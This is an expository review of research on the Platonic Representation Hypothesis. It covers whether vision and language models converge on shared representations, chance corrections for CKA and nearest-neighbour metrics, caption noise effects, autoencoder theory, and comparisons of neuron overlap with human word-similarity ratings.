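Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. A masked autoencoder counts as learning many tasks, because each choice of hidden patches creates a different one.

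They also describe an idealised case in which convergence must occur. Some networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. At the optimum, the similarity of observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} .$$

If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, any two pictures occur together as often as their captions do, so a network trained on the pictures learns the same similarities as one trained on the captions. Real captions leave things out, and one picture can have many captions, so this proof doesn't cover them.

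One experiment compared 78 vision models using photographs of places. Models that could solve more tasks were more alike in which photographs they represented as close together. The models included classifiers, masked autoencoders and networks trained to match altered copies of an image, but no GANs, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about GANs.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16. The researchers left open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

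### Similarity by chance

Wide networks can get high similarity scores even when their features are unrelated. For two independent sets of $d$ random Gaussian features measured on $n$ inputs, linear CKA averages about $d/(n+d)$, or 0.5 when $d$ and $n$ are both 1,024. The expected overlap between their $k$ nearest neighbours is only $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and the same $n$. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match raises scores further, and deeper networks have more pairs.

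*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which picture. The researchers set a threshold near the top of the shuffled scores and rescaled the scores above it, so that a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 would become 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

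The correction may have removed part of the trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that when researchers correct the best score over all layers, the layer with the highest chance score largely sets the threshold. This chance score can grow faster with model size than the real score. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. At fixed layers the correction did not reverse the trend, so whether overall arrangements converge remains open.

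### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Nearest neighbours tend to be more alike in a large collection than in a small one. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other car. Among millions, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pairs. The overlap of ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they instead kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because two vision models or two language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections.

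Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with long captions. Agreement between the two kinds of model was 83 to 92% as high as agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58% as high with RSA. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three main directions of each representation, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The two kinds of model therefore share a broad layout but arrange the details differently.

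### How captions affect the results

A caption describes only part of a picture, and different captions of the same picture mention different parts. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats these differences as measurement noise and writes the observed score as

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \mathrm{CKA}^{*} A_x A_y ,$$

where $\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ compares the average representation of each scene and the factors $A_x$ and $A_y$, at most 1, measure how reliable the pictures and captions are. If the variation between captions of one scene matches the variation between scenes in every direction, a single caption has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of five has 0.83.

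The correction can change which model looks best. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million weights agreed more with the vision model than any 7-billion-weight language model Kutlu tested. After the correction, the encoder fell behind the Pythia models on video clips.

Captions also seem to explain part of a disagreement about newer models. On the Wikipedia captions, Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer followed the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.46 between knowledge scores and neighbour overlap on those captions, but 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so a caption's quality seems to matter more than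 its length. Scores on mathematical problems had no significant relation to overlap.

With good captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. A score of 0.3 is substantial compared with that of CLIP, which scored lower even though it learned from paired pictures and text to represent both in a common space.

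*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a representation depends on both the model and the data it receives, so the model alone is unlikely to explain why different networks' representations are similar. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on what the shared representation would be.

### When two autoencoders agree

Two linear autoencoders can keep the same subspace but use different codes within it. Shi and colleagues work out when the distances in those codes agree. If training follows the gradient exactly, the initial weights determine how much each run stretches the code, so the similarity between two runs, measured by CKA, is almost surely below 1, even with more data. A penalty on large weights makes the distances agree, as does using the same weights to encode and decode.

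Different training objectives can also produce different distances between the same inputs. In a simplified model, Shi and colleagues prove that two methods of learning from related pairs put all distances in the same order but give them different sizes. At one setting, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 under one method become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96 under the other. Every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, but CKA is below 1. Experiments on trained networks that don't meet the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of their predictions, so the theorems explain how agreement can vary but don't predict it for large models.

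### Shared structure and human concepts

Two networks could agree perfectly because both track greenery. For reasons like this, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure doesn't establish what a network represents, and that a stronger test would examine how networks use their representations in tasks. Comparing networks with people tests whether the shared structure resembles human concepts, but it doesn't settle what the networks represent either.

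Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, made this comparison for three Pythia language models. For each word, they looked for neurons whose activity separated sentences containing that word from sentences about other things. They then measured how many of these neurons two words shared, and compared this overlap with people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs.

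The correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model and 0.79 for the largest, close to the 0.84 between people. Of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" in the largest model, 42% also responded to "animal", compared with at most 8% in the control comparisons.

This is good evidence that a network trained without class labels can organise concepts much as people do. It is weaker evidence that the structure comes from the world, because these models learned from text written by people who had already divided the world into dogs, cats and animals.
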